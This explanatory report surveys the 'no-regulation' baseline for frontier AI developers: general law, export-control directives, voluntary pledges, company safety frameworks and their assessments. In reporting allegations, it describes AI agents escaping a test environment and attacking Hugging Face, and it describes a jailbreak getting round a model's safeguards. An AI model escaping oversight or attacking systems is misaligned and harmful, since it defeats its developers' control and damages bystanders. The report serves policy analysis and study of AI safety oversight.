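# What the no-regulation baseline for frontier AI consists of

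## What "no regulation" means for frontier AI

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead in the United States, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

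Since 2024, legislators in the European Union and three US states have passed safety rules for frontier AI developers. Others, including the US president and the Speaker of the House of Representatives, have argued that such rules are unnecessary. Both positions depend on a judgement about what would restrain developers without them. The baseline here means everything that would still restrain a frontier developer if no law set safety rules specific to AI.

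### Catastrophic harms and the proxies for them

Three kinds of harm dominate the debate. Someone might use a model to help make a weapon that kills many people. A model might carry out, or help with, a cyberattack on a very large scale. Or a model might slip out of the control of the people who run it. California, New York and Illinois have written all three into almost identical definitions of "catastrophic risk", which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sets out in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

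- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft, that the model commits without human supervision
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Harm from information that was already public does not count. The EU's rules are broader, also covering large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, and the International AI Safety Report adds systemic effects such as mass job losses.

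Nobody can directly measure the chance that a given model will contribute to any of this, so legislators use measurable proxies for the risk. The most common is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations a second a little over three years. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same threshold. The state laws add a second proxy, annual revenue above $500 million, to identify the "large" developers that have heavier duties.

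A test score could also serve as a threshold, though the state laws don't use one. For example, a rule might require extra safeguards for any model that completes more than half of a fixed set of simulated network break-ins without human help. The score would be a more direct measure of the danger than a count of operations, but the developer wouldn't know it until there was a model to test.

### The law that would remain

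Repealing every AI statute would leave most of the law in place. A customer could still sue a developer for breaking a contract. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, would still let injured people claim damages, even if they had never dealt with the company. Breaking into a computer system would still be a crime, whatever tool the intruder used. Consumer law would still forbid deceptive claims, so regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that advertised safeguards it did not have. A company that misled investors about a material risk would still face penalties under securities law.

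President Trump relied on this point when he posted in September 2026, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" (quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). He is right that such laws exist. But these general laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong, such as a broken promise, an injury, an intrusion or a false statement. They do not set a standard that a model has to meet before its developer releases it.

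### Powers that governments use case by case

Governments also hold broad powers, mostly created for other purposes, that they can use against a single company at short notice. The clearest example so far came in June 2026.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme that let the federal government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff, and that Anthropic had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of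 complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The two sides gave different reasons. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specifics and that the concern was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, that had turned up only minor, already known software flaws. It added that other companies' public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, which the official said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Fox Business).

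The ban lasted under three weeks. By 1 July Fable 5 was widely available again, while Mythos 5 had returned only for US organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). In the meantime OpenAI had agreed, at the administration's request, to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers first. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reads that agreement as a response to the ban on Anthropic's models. That is plausible, though OpenAI described its decision as part of its continuing engagement with the government.

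The government did not say at the time which law allowed the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That statute lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence because it may assist the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but it had never used one to bar all foreigners worldwide from a product.

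The 2018 act is a general export law, so this kind of power would survive the repeal of every AI safety statute and belongs to the baseline. It is also strong, since one letter took two leading models off the market within hours, with no lawsuit and before any publicly reported disaster. It does much less to give the public confidence. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) described the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system, and notes that the administration reportedly finished the details of its voluntary scheme in early August and then declined to publish them. The Center is a political opponent of this administration, but the libertarian Cato Institute has a similar complaint. Writing for Cato in *We're Setting Guardrails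 on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) says that the government's power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits". Unless the criteria are published, developers cannot design models to meet them, and the public cannot tell whether a model on sale has passed any standard.

### AI-specific law in December 2026

Some recent laws set safety rules for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have all legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as John Bailey describes in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The table shows the law as of 5 December 2026.

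| Law | Status | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state |
| New York, RAISE Act | Governor signed it in December 2025; the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Close to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Governor signed it on 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 | The same template, plus a yearly independent audit |
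| European Union, AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025; the 2024 text allows fines for breaching them from August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
| United States, federal | No frontier safety statute; several bills pending | See below |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the European regime covers more models, risks and harms than any US state law. The EU sets a lower compute threshold, and it can also designate smaller models that it thinks pose a systemic risk.

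The fullest proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and block state laws on AI development for three years. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to run a testing programme for advanced AI. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want to require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

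The state laws could also be blocked by Congress or struck down in court. CSIS recounts that in 2025 Congress considered, then dropped, a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. If it had passed without a federal law to replace what it blocked, the United States would have moved close to the no-regulation baseline. That December, an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

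### Where the baseline is still the actual position

For the largest developers, the no-regulation baseline is now mostly hypothetical, because they sell in California and Europe and are unlikely to build a separate, less documented model for a state like Ohio. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three state laws to work as a de facto national standard for this reason.

The baseline still describes the present in several respects, however. A developer whose models stay under 10<sup>26</sup> operations has no duties under the state frontier laws, no matter how capable those models are, and one above that line with revenue of $500 million or less is exempt from the heavier duties. No state audit requirement applies until 2028. The safety planning these laws require centres on catastrophic risk as they define it, so it need not cover an attack that does $800 million of damage and kills nobody.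 People in countries with no comparable law have no domestic AI-specific rule to invoke. Even where the state laws apply in full, the developer writes its own safety framework and so largely decides what level of safety is enough.

This overlap complicates the evidence. A safety framework that a company published in 2024 is some evidence of what companies do without a legal duty, but the same company's 2026 version is harder to interpret because California now requires one. Even the early frameworks are imperfect evidence, since companies could see legislation coming when they wrote them. CSIS describes a "complex coevolution" in which state laws borrowed from industry practice while companies adjusted to governments. Companies' observed behaviour therefore probably overstates somewhat what they would do if they were sure that no law would ever follow.

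### Assurance, and five questions to ask

Whether the baseline is good enough depends on what one wants from it. A developer might be careful and its models harmless without anyone outside the company having good reason to think so. Assurance is well-founded confidence, held by people outside the company, that a model's risks are kept within a stated limit. A company's good name alone is not enough to justify that confidence, and the confidence of its own engineers does not count, however justified, because they are not outsiders. The claim "this model cannot give an untrained person substantial help in making a nerve agent" states a limit that someone could test, while "this model is safe" states no limit.

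This kind of confidence is scarce at present. In a paper on auditing, Brundage et al. (2026) write that people outside the leading companies cannot reliably tell whether those companies' claims about safety and security are true. In the June dispute, for example, Anthropic said that government bodies, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The government thought the bypass it had heard about was serious enough to withdraw the model. An outsider reading the news that weekend had no way to judge which side was right.

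Five questions help to establish how much assurance a given mechanism provides.

1. Does it act before harm? Compensation is a poor remedy for mass death. A mechanism that operates only afterwards can still help if the prospect of it changes what a developer does beforehand, but then one needs evidence that it does.
2. Can an outsider check it? If only the company knows whether it has kept to a commitment, the public is back to trusting the company.
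3. Does breaking it cost more than keeping it? Suppose that keeping a commitment costs C in delay and lost sales, that someone detects a breach with probability p, and that detection costs the company L. A company that looked only at money would keep the commitment when p × L is greater than C. A large penalty does little if p is close to zero.
4. Does it hold when competitors do not follow? Speaker Mike Johnson, who said of AI companies in September that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate", also warned against losing America's edge to China. A company that slows down alone feels the same worry about its rivals.
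5. Does its force grow with harm to bystanders? A bystander is someone who suffers harm from a product without having bought or used it. Customers can take their business elsewhere when a model fails them. Bystanders have no business to take, and in the worst cases they would be most of the victims.

The baseline consists of the general law and the ad hoc powers described above, and six other mechanisms. Companies make pledges, which are public promises that no AI-specific law obliges them to make or keep. They write safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. People who suffer harm can sue for damages. Insurers can charge a risky developer more, attach conditions to its cover or refuse to cover it. Investors and owners can use their votes and money to influence how a company behaves. Customers, employees and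 the wider public can withdraw their trust, in which case the company loses sales, staff and political goodwill.

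## Public pledges by AI companies

A pledge differs from a contract or a law mainly in who can enforce it. In a contract, each side gives something in exchange, and either can sue if the other defaults. A law binds a company whether or not it agrees, and a public authority can usually punish a breach. A technical standard describes how to do something well, such as managing the risks of an AI system, but nobody has to follow it unless a contract or a law requires it. A company's pledge is a promise to the public, which has given nothing in return and so normally cannot sue. Courts sometimes enforce a promise if a particular person relied on it and lost something as a result, but few members of the public could show that about a promise to test models carefully.

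OpenAI has made binding promises as well as pledges. In 2025 it wanted to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object after winning concessions. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, counts 20 of them. One requires directors to put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed, the state's position depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told it. This gives the attorney general grounds to reopen the matter if the information was false, whereas the pledges below give nobody that kind of leverage.

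### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to accept eight commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

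- have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), including help with weapons, hacking and self-replication
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that someone would need in order to run a copy of the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users to recognise AI-generated audio and images
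- publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do
- prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

An outsider could check some of these pledges, such as whether a company pays people who report flaws. Others are too vague to break, such as the seventh, under which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The pledges about particular models at first covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they excluded weaker models with one dangerous speciality.

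The companies set no deadlines and agreed no penalty for breach. They intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, but didn't specify whether a state law would count, so it is unclear whether California's SB 53 has already released them from some of their promises. Fortune (2023) pointed out that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

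The next large round of pledges came at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More joined later, and the Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were not among the signatories.

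The Seoul signatories did accept a deadline, each agreeing to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also made a much stronger promise than any in the White House list. The UK government, which organised the commitments with South Korea, announced that "in the extreme" the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. However, each company decides for itself what counts as sufficient, and again the signatories agreed no penalty.

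### What the companies have disclosed

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check on those commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company got a point only if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The two had agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, which is modest because two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

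The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%.

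Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three indicators. The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be right, because if the other two companies met one indicator each, the total is 8 out of 48 points, or about 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding people who report flaws, which is odd because a reward scheme does little good unless people know about it.

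The highest average score, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that made no audio or images received full scores. The average among the eight that did was 84%.

These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but a company might protect its weights very well without publishing how. It might even be right to withhold the details, since they could help a thief. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A high score is equally weak evidence that a company behaves well. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

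The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because every company in the study had signed, leaving no comparison group. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored well because their business practices already fitted the commitments better.

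Outsiders can occasionally see for themselves whether a company keeps a pledge. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* recounts an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. That pledge was easier to check than most because the institute knew whether it had received the access. When a company promises to monitor its own systems, no outside party receives anything, so a breach may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

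### Liability for misleading statements

Consumer law gives the authorities one way to act on a company's pledge. The US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the commission's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

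In the best-known case, the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook in 2011 of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled, and the resulting order took effect in 2012. In 2019 Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty for breaking that order. The commission can rarely fine a company for a first deception. It usually has to obtain an order and then catch the company breaking it. State attorneys general are often better placed to seek penalties, because most states have similar laws against deception and many allow them for a first violation.

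States have begun to use these laws against a frontier developer. Florida was the first to do so, in June 2026, when its attorney general accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT while marketing it to the public, including children. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful. Most of the alleged harms involve ordinary users, such as encouragement of suicide or dangerous medical advice, but the states also cite the Hugging Face intrusion, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. People who say they were injured have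 also brought private suits. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

The October suits accuse OpenAI of putting up a façade of safety and cite, as one example, its unfulfilled promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. This is presumably its July 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Nobody outside the company could have sued simply because OpenAI did not deliver the 20%, but a state can still argue that the promise helped persuade families that the product was safe.

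California's suit, filed in November, comes closer to catastrophic risk. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He says the company instead ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from the test environment in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas mostly with material already public. None of the states' cases has come to trial, so these remain allegations.

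If the states win, pledges will be more binding than their wording suggests. But this kind of liability can also reward a company for saying less. Two developers might test dangerous models in equally insecure environments, with only the first publishing an account of its round-the-clock monitoring. If agents escaped from both, a prosecutor would have a much better deception case against the first, even though Wang and colleagues would have given it the higher score. A cautious lawyer at either company would probably recommend replacing "20% of our computing power" with "significant investment in safety", which is almost impossible to prove false.

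Staying silent does not fully protect a company, because describing safeguards while omitting their known failures can still mislead, and consumer statutes also cover unfair conduct. California has added a claim of public nuisance, which does not depend on what OpenAI told anyone. Deception law nevertheless fits the largest harms poorly, because it protects people who are choosing what to buy. A bystander harmed when an escaped AI agent disables a hospital's computers was not relying on the developer's website. The penalties also need not match the damage, since California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation and the total depends on how a court counts violations.

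### Self-policing in chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves, with very different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, American chemical companies, worried about their reputation and new laws, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member of their trade association had to sign up to principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. But in its first decade the programme had no independent inspections and no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

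Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) by comparing members with other US chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They used data on toxic emissions that existed only because federal law required factories to report it. The firms that joined tended to pollute more than others in their line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than the firms that stayed out. King and Lenox concluded that some companies had used membership to benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Their study is stronger evidence than anything available on AI pledges, because it had a comparison group and a measure of conduct that did not depend on what companies chose to publish.

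The nuclear industry did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from rival operators, inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account, describes how chief executives learned each other's grades at a private annual meeting, where a bad grade was humiliating. A bad grade could also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's assessments into account. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply over the following two decades, but government regulation also became stricter, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

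Sanctions were an important part of the difference, but INPO had other advantages. Its inspectors could observe plants directly. Operators also had a strong interest in each other's behavior, because they knew another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country, and because federal law made them share the cost of a large accident.

INPO also had the backing of a regulator. For years it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and the owner did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's record is therefore evidence that self-policing can work alongside a regulator with the power to close a plant, but much weaker evidence about a baseline with no regulator.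 Because INPO keeps its grades confidential, the public's assurance came largely from the commission.

The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments, but it does not inspect or grade its members.

### The limits proposed in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more ambitious pledge in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They want companies to agree on the limits together so that cautious ones do not fall behind. They point out that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable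 models in September "at a real competitive cost".

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a passage has n tokens (words or pieces of words) and that the model gave the i-th correct token a probability of p<sub>i</sub>. Then

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>), and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>.

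A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his admission that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". That disadvantage to OpenAI makes the proposal somewhat more credible.

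Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This goes too far, since a numerical limit would be a real constraint on a company that accepted it, but nobody has yet proposed a number.

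Anthropic replied on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that then teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. It is also easy to game. And a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable through more reinforcement learning, so the limit might change how companies improve their models without slowing their progress.

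Even with a better measure, companies would have to calculate it in the same way on the same text, and someone would have to confirm that no company had trained its model on that text. An outside checker would need access to unreleased models.

Recent experience suggests that companies will allow this kind of access but restrict what the public learns from it. In October 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). That is better than Anthropic's word alone, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot see. Anthropic's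 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan that goes further, in which embedded evaluators from several organisations would verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. This would be much more like INPO if the evaluators could publish a breach without the company's permission.

Better checking would also reduce the penalty needed to deter a breach. Suppose that stopping at an agreed limit for two months costs a company $2 billion. If it has a 10% chance of being caught when it carries on, the penalty must exceed $20 billion to make stopping cheaper. If on-site evaluators raised that chance to 80%, a penalty above $2.5 billion would be enough. Companies could create such a penalty without a new law, for instance by signing a contract under which each deposits money that it forfeits if the evaluators find a breach. They would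 need careful legal advice, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may violate antitrust law.

The hardest part is probably getting developers to participate. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not sign even the much weaker Seoul commitments. American companies might still keep to a limit while they believed that developers outside the agreement were well behind, but they would be more tempted to abandon it as their lead shrank.

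## Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

A safety framework sets out how a company will test its models and act on the results. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but no Chinese developer.

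### From a named danger to a release decision

The company alone chooses which dangers to list. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk and said it would rely on its terms of use and on monitoring instead (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). Anthropic has no category for cyberattacks, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). This step is the easiest to check because anyone can read the lists and object to a gap.

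Next the company sets a capability threshold, the level of an ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's "High" threshold is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Its "Critical" threshold is a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can do the whole job without a person once connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's lower threshold is significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind's is help that leads to extra expected harm "at severe scale". Outsiders would struggle to apply these definitions because nobody has attached numbers to "meaningful", "significant" or "severe".

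Staff then test how close a model is. They set it questions in laboratory biology, ask experts to grade its advice, and run uplift trials, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. The tests have to bring out the best the model can do, since a determined attacker would. In its 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for this, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Developers publish summaries of their results and sometimes let governments or specialist firms run their own tests, but the developer usually picks the testers and decides how much time they get.

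The company has the most discretion in judging the results. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board. At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. These judgments are getting harder to make. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, an ability that was one of its thresholds at the time. It added that ruling out this ability now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

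If a model crosses the threshold, the company applies the safeguards. For biological weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), limits who can be exempted from them, pays outsiders who find a way past them, and protects the model's weights from theft. Outsiders can attack the classifiers through the public product, but they cannot inspect the defences around the weights. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that its own staff had missed for eleven months, as the security blog ai.rud.is pointed out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

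Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contained conditions for halting a release, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Almost nobody outside the company can see a model that it keeps for its own staff, even though the staff might already be using that model to write the code for its successor.

### Three frameworks compared

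The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The trust in the second column is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no stock in the company and elect most of its board.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
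| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons; models with unintended aims in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; models with unintended aims |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or delegate; a board committee can reverse it | Internal governance bodies |
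| Outside review | Compulsory if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report has significant redactions; the trust can also ask for one | When OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | At the company's discretion |
| Power to amend | The board, after consulting the trust | The company | The company |
| If a rival goes ahead | Anthropic recommends the strictest measures to the whole industry and does not promise to follow them alone | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on conditions | Some measures may depend on whether others adopt them |

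Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but both companies now also have a separate document for their legal duties.

All three companies leave themselves room to do less if a competitor does less. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The trade outlet AI News, in *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, interpreted the provision as a sign of growing competitive pressure. Two months earlier, Google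 DeepMind had written in version 2.0 of its framework that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some dangers. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, so if three companies already sell such models, a fourth protects few people by holding back. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each developer's models add a separate chance of disaster. If four developers each run an independent 1% risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup>, or about 3.9%. If one developer drops out and the other three continue, the chance falls to about 3.0%. The company invoking the clause also judges for itself how bad its rival's safeguards are, probably without having seen them.

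Anthropic's policy also commits it to delay its models in two situations. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor near the same level can make a strong case for safety, it promises to match them and to delay its own models until it can. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Both promises depend on knowledge of competitors' unreleased work that Anthropic will seldom have, as it acknowledges in the policy. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, where two or three developers are close together and at least one of them is careless.

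### How the frameworks score

The most detailed assessment comes from the non-profit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. The paper gives each company a score on each criterion, 780 in total, with quotations and reasons, so a company that disagrees can find the exact point of disagreement.

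Their ideal framework starts with a risk tolerance, the most risk the company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. For example, the company might accept less than one chance in 10,000 per year of contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people. It then derives pairs of measurable conditions from this tolerance. If a model completes half of a set of simulated break-ins, say, its safeguards must stop 99% of attempts to misuse it. If the company cannot reach 99%, it pauses.

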